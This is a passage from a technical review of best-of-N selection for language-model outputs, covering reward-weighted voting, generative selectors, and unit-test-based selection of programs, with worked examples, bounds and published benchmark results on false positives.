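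An unfamiliar answer may of course be right, and a common mistake gets little or no penalty.

### Reward-weighted voting

Voting makes it hard for one overrated candidate to win. In *reward-weighted voting*, the system groups candidates by final answer, adds up the reward scores in each group and returns the answer with the largest total. As N grows, an answer's share of the total score settles in proportion to

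probability of the answer × average score of the candidates that give it.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove that accuracy therefore converges to the share of problems on which the correct answer has the largest product. The expected shortfall from this limit shrinks exponentially with N, so extra samples soon make little difference.

Suppose the correct answer appears in 30% of candidates with an average score of 0.8, and one wrong answer appears in 40% with an average score of 0.5. Multiplying frequency by average score gives 0.24 and 0.20, so weighted voting returns the correct answer where a plain majority vote would not. If the wrong answer's average score were 0.65, its product would be 0.26 and weighted voting would return it instead. Accuracy on this problem would then fall from 30% with one sample to zero with many. Convergence protects against rare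 overrated answers, but accuracy can still fall as samples are added.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K and MATH, weighted voting consistently beat plain voting, but both levelled off as the number of samples grew. Changing how the candidates are generated can raise this limit. A tree search that uses step scores to decide which partial solutions to extend reached 46.8% on MATH-500 with 32 solutions from Llemma-7B, compared with 45.5% for weighted voting over 256 independent samples.

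*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that weighted voting can fail for every large N even when the reward is exact. For example, suppose the correct answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, while a partly correct one has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 30%. Multiplying reward by probability gives 0.10 and 0.15, so the partly correct answer wins, whereas best-of-N would find the correct one. The paper's alternative discards rare answers, then picks the remaining answer with the highest reward. Its performance provably does not degrade as N grows, but it loses any correct answer rarer than the cutoff.

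Voting works only where answers can be matched. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so voting on code means running the programs and grouping them by output, as AlphaCode did.

### Comparing candidates side by side

Unlike a reward model, a *generative selector* is a language model that reads the problem and several candidates together, reasons about them and outputs the number of the one it judges best. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small one, Qwen3-1.7B, rewarding it for choosing a correct candidate. Each training example had 2 to 16 candidates, of which at least one and at most half were correct. The correctness labels came from a symbolic answer checker for mathematics and from unit tests for code.

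The table shows selection among eight candidates from Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Selector | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (one candidate) | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Majority vote | 52.6% | – |
| 1.7B model, prompted only | 38.3% | 34.7% |
| 1.7B model, trained on mathematics | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| 1.7B model, trained on code | 44.6% | 36.8% |
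| 8B model, prompted only | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Coverage | 60.0% | 45.6% |

On mathematics, training brought the small selector close to one almost five times its size. It beat a majority vote by only about half a problem on this 30-problem exam, but by 36.3% to 25.0% on a harder competition, HMMT 2025. On code, the small selector achieved only 28% of the possible gain over a single candidate, compared with 64% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the weaker result on code to noisy labels from the unit tests and the wider range of things to check in a program.

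All these results use eight candidates, so they give little evidence about whether accuracy would decline at large N. A large pool would also take a lot of compute. The candidates have to fit into one prompt (the team discarded training prompts above 16,000 tokens), and the selector may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it chooses.

### Requirements and limits

Each remedy has something to set and most need something extra at answer time.

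| Method | Extra requirement when answering | What to set |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson with HedgeTune | None | N or μ |
| Soft best-of-N | None | N and λ |
| InferenceTimePessimism | A known maximum score | β |
| Random choice from the top N/M | None | M |
| SLOP | Log-probabilities, usually from several models | One weight per model |
| Caution | A second network and the reward model's internal features | Penalty weight |
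| Reward-weighted voting | Answers that can be matched | How scores become votes |
| Generative selector | A reasoning model and a long prompt | Candidates per prompt |

Choosing these settings well requires trusted labels from problems like those the system will face, and a setting tuned on one kind of problem can fail on another. Using one β or λ for all prompts is also still a compromise, as it is with N. For a team that already has labels and a fixed generator, best-of-N with a moderate, tested N is hard to beat. The other rules are more attractive when N has to be large or the reward model is weak.

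No adjustment to the selection rule can separate a correct answer from a wrong one with the same score. Khattar and colleagues tested this by allowing only movements that the flawed simulator predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that still selected an unsafe movement rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75, and no filter based on the same predictions could have caught them. Similarly, if 1% of programs are correct and another 1% are wrong but receive the same scores, a rule that uses only the scores can be right at most half the time, whereas running the code might separate them.

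## Selecting with unit tests

Selection with unit tests, which run the code instead of scoring its text, usually goes as follows:

1. Run every candidate on the visible tests and discard those that fail.
2. Have a model write further tests.
3. Run every surviving candidate on every generated test.
4. Rank the survivors by how many tests they pass, or by a rule that also counts how many programs behave alike.
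5. Break any tie for first place.

Selecting programs that pass the visible example tests can provide much of the gain from unit-test selection. Chen and colleagues measured this filter on its own when they introduced CodeT, which adds generated tests. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 wrote 1,000 programs for each of 165 competition problems. A single program solved 1.0% of the problems, and a pick from the programs that passed one example test solved 9.9%. Adding the generated tests lowered accuracy slightly, to 9.6%, which the team attributed to poor tests. On the introductory problems of the APPS benchmark, the filter raised accuracy from 29.3% to 43.6%, and the generated tests then raised it to 49.6%.

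The same limit appears with a newer model. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on LiveCodeBench, whose problems come with an average of 2.6 visible tests. A single generated program was correct 28.6% of the time. Selecting among 32 programs raised this to 43.0% with generated tests alone, 46.0% with visible tests alone and 46.2% with both. Tests from a model that has not been trained to write them are therefore valuable when a problem has no visible tests, but add little when the problem already has good ones.

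To write a test, CodeT gives the model the problem description, the function's header with an empty body, and the start of an assert statement, which the model completes with an input and an expected output. The prompt omits the problem's own examples. CodeT samples 100 completions and keeps the first five valid tests from each, so a problem can have up to 500 tests. Testing 100 programs can therefore take up to 50,000 runs, each limited to a tenth of a second. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses the same method for HumanEval+ but stops at 100 tests on LiveCodeBench, where longer problems make tests take more compute to write.

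### Pass-count and agreement

In the earlier task of returning the second-largest distinct value, programs A, B and C pass the visible test. Suppose another program, E, also passes. It finds the largest value and then the largest of the values below it, so it is correct, like B. A model then writes five tests, but the last one is wrong: its expected output is 7, and the correct output is 4.

| Program | [5, 9, 1] → 5 | [4, 4, 2, 8] → 4 | [10, 20, 30, 40] → 30 | [−1, −5] → −5 | [7, 7, 4] → 7 (wrong test) | Tests passed |
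|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 |
| B (correct) | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 4 |
| C (wrong) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | 3 |
| E (correct) | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 4 |

Pass-count returns A, because A makes the same mistake as the test. CodeT instead groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by

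number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass.

B and E together score 2 × 4 = 8, A scores 5 and C scores 3, so CodeT returns B or E. In practice, CodeT uses the square root of the number of programs, which makes a large group that passes few tests less likely to be chosen. The scores are then 5.7, 5 and 3, and the choice is the same.

The rule relies on wrong programs rarely being wrong in the same way. If the model had written program A twice, that pair would have scored 7.1 and won. On HumanEval, agreement sometimes favors the correct programs and sometimes favors wrong ones. In one problem, the program must detect whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. Six wrong programs that only looked for a withdrawal passed 255 tests, while 79 correct ones passed 248, but the rule selected the correct ones because more of them agreed. In another problem, the program must check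 whether a string's length is prime. Twenty programs that counted 1 as prime passed 205 tests and beat nine correct programs that passed 222.

Which rule selects better depends on the tests. With code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, CodeT reached 65.8%, pass-count 58.4%, group size alone 55.9% and a single greedy answer 47.0%. With the weaker code-cushman-001, pass-count reached only 29.9%, below the 33.5% of a greedy answer, while CodeT reached 44.5%. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, compared the rules on about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all from GPT-3.5-Turbo:

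| Rule | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 58.8% | 66.8% |
| Pass-count | 69.5% | 68.6% |
| CodeT | 67.9% | 71.9% |
| ACES (optimised weights) | 74.4% | 72.4% |

Pass-count solves about three more problems than CodeT on HumanEval+ but about 14 fewer on MBPP, where more of the tests favoured wrong programs. Agreement among programs probably matters more as tests get worse, because it is a second source of evidence.

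ACES keeps pass-count's simplicity but weights the tests. It holds out one test, ranks the programs by the others, and checks whether programs that pass the held-out test rank above those that fail it. The measure is the share of such pairs in the right order, counting ties as half. In the table, A and C pass the wrong test, and B and E fail it. On the other four tests A ties with B and E, and C loses to both, so the share is 1/4. Anything at or below 1/2 gets a weight of zero. The simpler version of ACES sets the weight of every other test to

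(share − 1/2) × p(1 − p),

where p is the fraction of programs that pass. Sun and colleagues prove that, in expectation, this is nearly proportional to how much likelier a correct program is to pass the test than a wrong one. The proof requires the average test to favour correct programs. If most tests contained the same mistake, the method would reject the good ones. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reuses CodeT's agreement rule for a similar purpose, to discard invalid tests.

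With the wrong test removed, the four remaining tests reject only C, leaving A, B and E tied, so a random pick is right two times in three. One way to break the tie, used by AlphaCode, is to run the tied programs on more inputs, without knowing the right outputs, and choose from the largest group whose outputs match. On [7, 7, 4], A returns 7 while B and E return 4, so the choice is B or E. Filtering by tests first helps. Chen and colleagues found that grouping by output alone also puts together programs that always return 0 or an empty string, which can form a large wrong group. A reward model can also break ties.

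### How accuracy grows with the number of tests

The first few dozen tests bring most of the gain. With code-davinci-002, CodeT's accuracy on HumanEval was 56.5% with up to 10 tests per problem, 63.9% with up to 50 and 65.8% with up to 500.

In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied both the number of programs and the number of tests. For each HumanEval+ problem, one model wrote 200 programs and another wrote 100 tests. Each test could contain several inputs, and a program had to get all of them right to pass. They selected the program that passed the most tests. They resampled from these pools to estimate accuracy with fewer programs or tests.

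When GPT-4o wrote the tests, adding more of them raised accuracy by 11 percentage points for programs from Llama3-8B and by 5 for those from Llama3-70B. The weaker generator left more room for improvement. The team set aside problems that no program solved and divided the rest into five groups by the share of correct programs. Extra tests helped most in the harder groups. On an easy problem, most candidates are correct, so even a poor selector usually succeeds.

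More tests also made up for a weaker test writer. With one test per problem, Gemma-2-27B's tests were much worse at selecting solutions than Llama3.1-70B's, but with 100 they were about as good. Ma and colleagues suggest that Gemma's tests may be more varied.

In one setting, accuracy fell as the number of programs grew. Ma and colleagues compare this to the decline Cobbe and colleagues saw with a learned verifier, though the accuracy estimates all come from one pool of programs.

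### Sound tests and discriminative tests

A test is *sound* if its expected output is right, so that the correct solution passes it. It is *discriminative* if wrong programs fail it. The test [5, 9, 1] → 5 is sound but useless for choosing among the four programs, because all of them pass. The test [7, 7, 4] → 7 separates the programs but favors the wrong ones, because its expected output is wrong. With the expected output corrected to 4, it becomes the most useful test, because it rejects A and C and keeps B and E.

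Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, work out when more tests help pass-count. Suppose a share p of tests is sound, and that correct programs pass every sound test and fail every unsound one. A wrong program passes a sound test with probability a and an unsound one with probability b. Each new test then changes a correct program's lead over the wrong one by an average of

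μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b.

If μ is positive, the correct program will almost certainly be ahead with enough independent tests, but if μ is negative, more tests make the result worse.

This condition can be easy to meet. In one of the team's experiments, a was 36.5% and b was 9.1%, so μ is positive whenever more than about 13% of the tests are sound. The threshold is low because wrong programs and wrong tests seldom agree on the same wrong output. But these values are averages, and an individual wrong program can still outscore the correct ones. Program A passes all four sound tests and the unsound one, so a and b are both 1 and μ is −0.2. More tests from the same writer, with the same blind spot, would increase A's lead.

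Xu and colleagues derive a bound for a whole pool. Let α be the share of unsound tests, and let δ be the share of tests that are sound and reject a given wrong program, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If δ exceeds α and the pool of N programs contains a correct one, the probability of selecting a wrong program with K independent tests is at most

(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)²/2).

For 16 programs and a margin δ − α of 0.2, bringing this bound below 5% takes about 285 tests. With a margin of 0.4, it takes about 71. Doubling the margin cuts the number of tests needed by three quarters, which is the argument for training a better test writer. The bound is conservative because it assumes every unsound test helps the wrong program.

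### Training test writers

Ma and colleagues trained CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter test writer, on tests that Llama3.1-70B wrote for problems with known solutions. When a known solution failed a test, Llama3.1-70B used the error message to repair the test. The team then removed tests that failed to reject wrong programs from a weaker model. On MBPP+, training raised selection accuracy from 63.3% to 65.0% without this filter and to 66.3% with it.

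Newer methods use reinforcement learning, so the test writer practises on the mistakes that a model is making at the time. CURE, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each training problem the model writes 16 of each, and the system runs every program on every test. It also runs the programs on the problem's trusted tests, which decide which programs count as correct. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes. A generated test's reward depends on the correct programs:

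- If all of them pass the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any of them fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

This requires trusted tests but no reference solution.

The two-stage method of Xu and colleagues does require a reference solution. It also trains one model to write both programs and tests, but each prompt for a test includes a program that the model wrote recently. In stage 1, a test earns a reward of 1 if the reference solution passes it and it doesn't copy an example from the problem. Stage 2 begins once about 75% of tests meet this standard. Its prompts include only wrong programs, and a test earns 1 only if it meets the stage 1 standard and the program in the prompt fails it.

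The table applies these rules to tests for the four programs, with program A as the one shown in the prompt. It lists CURE's rewards before normalisation.

| Test | Sound? | Wrong programs that fail | CURE | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 9, 1] → 5 | yes | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| [10, 20, 30, 40] → 30 | yes | C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| [7, 7, 4] → 7 | no | none | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| [7, 7, 4] → 4 | yes | A and C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

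A reward for soundness alone is the same for the trivial first test as for the last one, so a model can earn it by writing tests that every program passes. When Wang and colleagues tried such a reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of sound tests and 14.7% of unsound ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward. If training starts directly with stage 2, a weak model almost never writes a test that is both sound and able to break the given program, so nearly every reward is zero and the model has little to learn from.

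Xu and colleagues also tested stage 1 alone on TACO, a set of programming problems, using the 7-billion-parameter model and 16 programs per problem. Adding generated tests to a visible test raised accuracy by 0.9 points after stage 1 and by 3.1 points, to 39.4%, after both stages. TACO has no visible tests, so the team treated one of the evaluation tests as visible, which inflates the accuracies but probably not the difference between the two gains.

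CURE's largest gains came on hard problems. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Codeforces contest problems, the share of accurate tests rose from 20.7% to 82.3%. The accuracy of single programs rose from 7.3% to 12.1%, and that of the program selected from 16 with 16 tests rose from 12.5% to 25.9%. Part of the gain in selection accuracy comes from better programs. But when GPT-4o-mini still wrote the programs, replacing only its tests with those of a CURE-trained 4-billion-parameter model raised selection accuracy by 5.5 points on average over five benchmarks. For the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was 1.8 points.

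More accurate unit tests do not always improve selection. For the reasoning model Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench, CURE raised test accuracy from 50.9% to 86.8%, but selection accuracy rose only from 80.0% to 80.6%. The wrong programs that are still selected may have bugs that correct but ordinary tests don't catch.

Training a model only to program does little for its tests. Xu and colleagues compared the alternatives on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 16 programs per TACO problem and no visible tests:

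| Training | One program | Selected with the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Programs only | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Tests only | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| Both, in two stages | 12.3% | 20.5% |

### Whether the test writer should see the candidates

A model that sees a candidate program when writing tests can look for that program's bugs, but it may also copy a bug into the expected output. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured this risk with 11 models and 318 Java methods that had known bugs. Each model wrote one set of tests from the buggy version and another from the fixed version.

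| Code in the prompt | Tests that pass the buggy version and fail the fixed one | Tests that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Tests in the middle column harm selection, because the wrong program passes them and the correct one fails. Stronger models also wrote such tests, and those that wrote the most bug-catching tests from fixed code also tended to write the most misguided ones from buggy code.

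As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose having the model describe what the method should do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. This raised the share of bug-catching tests to 4.50% and lowered the share of misguided ones to 2.69%. Adding the description while leaving the code in the prompt helped much less. The danger may be smaller in best-of-N, where the test writer has a problem statement that describes the program's intended behavior independently of the code.

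Another option is to tell the model that the program is incorrect, as *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) does. Its prompt also requests a valid input that breaks the program and the output a correct program would return. This suits debugging, but in selection we don't yet know which candidates are wrong.

For a model that hasn't been trained to write tests, the problem statement alone is probably the safer prompt. It also lets the system write tests and programs at the same time. Showing the model a candidate program makes more sense after training like stage 2, which rewards tests that break the program shown and gives no reward for unsound tests. At answer time, Xu and colleagues generate one test per candidate, pool the tests and run every candidate on all of them.

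A model trained to write tests also has to suit the problems. Xu and colleagues used CodeRM-8B's tests to select among programs written by their 7-billion-parameter model on TACO. Accuracy was 23.7%, slightly below the 24.1% for a single program. Selecting with the 7-billion-parameter model's own tests gave 35.4%.

### Dividing the budget

Once every candidate has a test, further tests bring small gains. With 32 programs per LiveCodeBench problem, Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with one test per candidate, 49.4% with two and 50.5% with four. A test took about a third as many tokens as a program, so going from one test to four used about as many tokens as writing 32 more programs. Whether those tokens are better used for tests or programs depends on whether the selection gap or low coverage causes more of the failures.

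Ma and colleagues tried to give harder problems more tests. They trained a small network to predict λ, the share of correct programs on a problem, and assigned each unit of budget to the problem where it would most increase

1 − (1 − λ)^b,

where b is the budget already assigned plus the new unit. After one unit each, another is worth 0.09 on a problem with λ = 0.9, 0.21 with λ = 0.3 and 0.01 with λ = 0.01. The rule therefore favours problems of middling difficulty over both extremes. It improved accuracy by at most about half a point on MBPP+, or two problems. The formula is the one for coverage, so it fits the number of programs better than the number of tests, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not carry over directly.

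How well a problem's tests separate correct programs from wrong ones matters more. Sun and colleagues grouped MBPP problems by this measure, using the true labels. Where the tests separated programs well, every rule solved at least 97% of problems. In the middle range, pass-count solved 35 of 89 problems and ACES solved 52. Where most tests favoured wrong programs, no rule solved more than one of 14 problems, and more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

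Training can make tests useful on harder problems. On TACO's second-hardest level, selecting with its own tests raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 2.8% to only 4.0% before two-stage training, and from 10.6% to 25.3% afterward.

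## Where unit-test selection stops improving

Suppose that 30% of a model's programs for a problem are correct, as in the earlier examples, and that another 3% are wrong but pass every test. The remaining 67% fail at least one test. The system samples N programs and returns one at random from those that pass everything. It has something to return unless all N programs fail, and 30 out of every 33 passing programs are correct, so

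accuracy = (1 − 0.67^N) × 0.909.

Accuracy rises from 73% at N = 4 to 87% at N = 8 and 91% at N = 16. It stays at 91% for larger N because only the first factor depends on N. Coverage keeps rising to almost 100%, which leaves a selection gap of 9 percentage points.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula. If a share p of programs is correct, and the tests accept a share τ of correct programs and a share f of wrong ones, then

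accuracy = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

In the example, τ is 1 and f is 4.3% (3 of the 70 wrong programs in every 100). The ceiling a/s is the share of passing programs that are correct. The proof also shows that a random passing program is exactly as likely to be correct as the first one that passes, so a system can stop sampling at the first pass without losing accuracy.

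According to the formula, tests that reject correct programs do less harm than tests that accept wrong ones. If f is zero, the ceiling is 100% for any τ above zero, and extra samples make up for the correct programs lost. But if the tests also accept some wrong programs, rejecting correct ones lowers the ceiling. If the tests in the example rejected half the correct programs, 15 correct programs would pass for every 3 wrong ones, and accuracy would level off at 83%.

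On a real benchmark, p, τ and f differ between problems, so the formula has to be averaged over the problems. Iyengar fitted this averaged formula to between 8 and 64 labelled programs per HumanEval problem and used it to predict accuracy at up to about 128 samples. The average error across 17 models was 1.7 percentage points. The formula assumes that samples are independent, which would not hold for a model that keeps writing nearly identical programs.

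### What would turn the plateau into a decline

In the reward-model example, 1% of candidates were wrong but outscored every correct one, so each new sample could replace a correct winner with a wrong one. Here the wrong programs only tie with the correct ones. A random choice among the tied programs picks wrong and correct ones in a ratio of 3 to 30, and more sampling doesn't change that ratio.

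Pass-count on generated tests can break the tie in favour of the wrong programs. Suppose the test writer adds one test with a wrong expected output. Every correct program fails it, but a third of the false positives make the same mistake as the test and pass. Now 1% of programs, all of them wrong, have the highest pass-count. The correct programs come one test lower, tied with the remaining 2% of false positives, and everything else scores lower still. Accuracy becomes

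(0.99^N − 0.67^N) × 30/32.

| N | Coverage | Accuracy, sound tests only | Accuracy with the wrong test added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 73% | 71% |
| 8 | 94% | 87% | 83% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 91% | 80% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 91% | 49% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 91% | 7% |

One bad test is enough to rank the false positives above the correct programs because the sound tests can't separate the two. If a few sound tests caught the 1%, those programs would rank below the correct ones again.

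Older models, at least, often write misleading tests, which Sun and colleagues define as tests that wrong programs pass more often than correct ones. Of the GPT-3.5-Turbo tests that some programs passed and others failed, 18.8% were misleading on HumanEval and 26.3% on MBPP. Good tests usually outweigh them. But on 52 of the 427 MBPP problems, the average test was no more likely to pass correct programs than wrong ones, and selection by pass count is most likely to get worse with more samples on those problems.

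The error bound of Xu and colleagues suggests how many tests it takes to prevent this. The bound is proportional to N − 1, so if their margin δ − α is 0.2, each doubling of the number of programs calls for about 35 more tests. Those tests take little compute, but the margin depends on the wrong program that is hardest to catch. A larger pool is more likely to include a program with the same blind spot as the test writer, for which the margin may be negative.

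### Why a weak model may never catch up

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on accuracy directly. They selected programs with the original HumanEval and MBPP tests and judged them with the extended tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each model they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval+ task and 50 per MBPP+ task. They collected 1,000 per HumanEval+ task from Command Light, a very weak model, because it often produced no passing program. They dropped tasks whose tests looked faulty, which left 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 321 MBPP+ tasks. They estimated the accuracy of resampling with an unlimited budget as the share of programs passing the original tests that also pass the extended ones, averaged over tasks.

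Models with lower single-sample accuracy had lower ceilings, and the relationship was close to linear across model families and on both benchmarks. For several models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, so they could not match one GPT-4o answer however many samples they drew. Similarly, the generator in the worked case has a ceiling of 91%, so it can never match a model that is right 92% of the time on its first attempt.

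Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the tests were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks. Better tests would therefore raise the ceilings, especially for weak models.

The team read ten false positives by hand. One program, from Code Llama 7B, was meant to sort a list of number words but dropped repeated words, a problem similar to the one in the earlier example. Another was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals, which the original tests missed because they contained only integers. Some programs were too slow on large inputs. A few cases are debatable because a task may not specify what to do with an empty list.

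In a separate experiment on style, false positives also followed instructions about naming, line length and comments less often than correct programs did.

Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and reports what looks like the opposite trend. Of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% passed the HumanEval tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but it measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong.

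Tests can miss a larger share of a strong model's mistakes even while a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong, because it makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85%. Out of 1,000 programs, the weak model writes 100 correct ones and about 14 wrong ones that pass the tests, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model writes 850 correct ones and about 47 wrong ones that pass, so 5% of its passing programs are wrong. Because the tests' error rates can change with the generator, a developer who switches to a better one should measure them again.

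### The cost of a false positive

A system's accuracy is the same whether it returns a wrong program or no program. But a wrong program that passes its tests may go into use with a hidden bug, whereas a user who gets no program at least knows that the problem is still unsolved.

Stroebl and colleagues measured how the best number of attempts changes with the penalty for returning a wrong program. Their system samples up to K programs and returns the first that passes the unit tests. A correct program earns 1 point, a false positive (a wrong program that passes) loses 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and returning nothing earns 0. They took 200 stored programs per HumanEval task, shuffled the order 1,000 times and averaged the reward at each K, with no penalty for computation. Even then, with a false-positive penalty of 4, the best K was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison.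 When the penalty was high enough, the best K was zero.

For a single problem, the best K is never an intermediate value such as three or five, because attempts are independent and the tenth has the same expected value as the first. In the worked case, each attempt has an expected benefit of 0.30 and an expected loss of 0.03 times the penalty for a false positive. It is therefore worth sampling until an attempt passes if the penalty is below 10, and not worth sampling at all if it is above 10.

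The model solves easy problems in the first attempt or two, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems. On those, correct programs are rare, and a larger share of the programs that pass the unit tests is wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with two groups of problems. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of problems are easy, with 87% of programs correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 problems, these numbers give:

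| Attempt | Easy problems still open | Hard problems still open | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 420 | 559 | 110 | 16% |
| 2 | 57 | 274 | 85 | 61 | 42% |
| 3 | 6 | 179 | 28 | 39 | 58% |
| 4 | 1 | 117 | 16 | 25 | 62% |

At every attempt, a program that passes the tests is wrong 4% of the time on an easy problem and 63% of the time on a hard one. The last column rises from 16% towards 63% only because the easy problems drop out, leaving a larger share of hard ones.

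The best number of attempts follows from the two columns of accepted programs. The first attempt is worthwhile if the harm from a false positive is less than about 5 times the benefit of a correct program (559/110), the second if it is less than 1.4 times, and the third if it is less than 0.7 times. If the harm is 4 times the benefit, the system should stop after one attempt. Accuracy alone would favor more attempts, because it rises from 56% after one attempt to 67% after three and eventually 72%.

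Real problems don't fall into two groups. The false-positive share rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families. For those families, many more attempts were therefore worthwhile when false positives did little harm. The team could not explain the difference between the models.

The same effect appears in mathematics, where *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) examines answers sampled to train a model. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, and one in ten answers to a problem passes, about 9% of the passing answers are wrong. If only one in fifty passes, about half are wrong. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, the share of false positives rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed, and language-model judges underestimated that share.

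### How far the results carry

The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any imperfect accept-or-reject test, but the measurements cover a narrower set of conditions. Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests, which they assumed never reject a correct program. They expect that model-written tests could widen the gap between weak and strong models. The strongest model they tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. They did not test other prompts, ways of making the samples more varied, or revising a program after it passes.

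The team assumed the cost ratios and offers no evidence about which ratio fits any real use, although the best K depends heavily on it. A ratio of 8 may be too low for code that handles passwords and far too high for a throwaway script that its user will check anyway.

### False positives in newer benchmarks

For newer models, the measured rate of errors among passing solutions depends on the quality of the benchmark's tests and on how hard someone looked for errors. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a low rate on LiveCodeBench, whose problems come from programming contests with tests designed to break wrong solutions. The team submitted 216 model-written repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests to the full judge of LeetCode, a programming exercise site, which rejected four (1.85%). The paper also cites a rate of 6.5% from a separate sample of 101. In *OJBench* (2025), another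 contest benchmark, all models, including reasoning models such as o4-mini, scored lower as the team ran more tests per problem.

Inadequate tests are a bigger problem for repository-level tasks. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that SWE-bench overestimated performance partly because it did not run test files that the original fix had left unchanged. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests did not run. It also wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote more tests to catch them.

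In one issue, the code had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

The team ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that the top 30 systems on the leaderboard had produced by the end of 2025, all of which passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading system dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, had rejected only 105 of these patches.

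Some of the rejected patches may be correct. The team found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 issues checked for details specific to the reference fix, and had to correct them. Excluding those issues lowers the rejected share to 15.2%. On a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so a difficult benchmark can still have weak tests.

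People wrote or chose these hidden tests to check a particular fix. A system choosing among its own patches usually has less information for judging them, so its false-positive rate is probably no lower.

### False positives in generated tests

In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 14,320 tests from four language models. About 20% did not run successfully, and wrong expected outputs accounted for 15.6% of the test failures. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found a higher failure rate, with only 56% to 59% of tests from a plain prompt passing. A test that doesn't compile does little harm to selection because it rejects every candidate alike, unlike a test with a wrong expected output.

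The tests that Shi and colleagues examined mostly used normal inputs. The models covered boundary cases that they could infer directly but struggled with other boundary cases, and they often didn't test unusual values or error handling. Such tests produce ties like the one in the worked case, and adding more tests of the same kind won't break those ties.

Adding varied tests helps. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added generated tests to a set of programming problems and measured the share of known wrong programs that passed every test. The average share fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, and the share did not rise on any problem, since an extra test cannot make a failing program pass. But on 134 of the 257 problems with generated tests, the stricter tests also rejected some programs that had counted as correct.

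The formula for the ceiling shows when this trade is worthwhile. If extra tests cut false positives in the worked case by the same factor, from 3% to about 0.8%, the ceiling rises from 91% to 97.5%. If they also reject half the correct programs, the ceiling is still 95%, but the system needs about twice as many samples to reach it. If they reject every correct program, the system can return only wrong programs or nothing.

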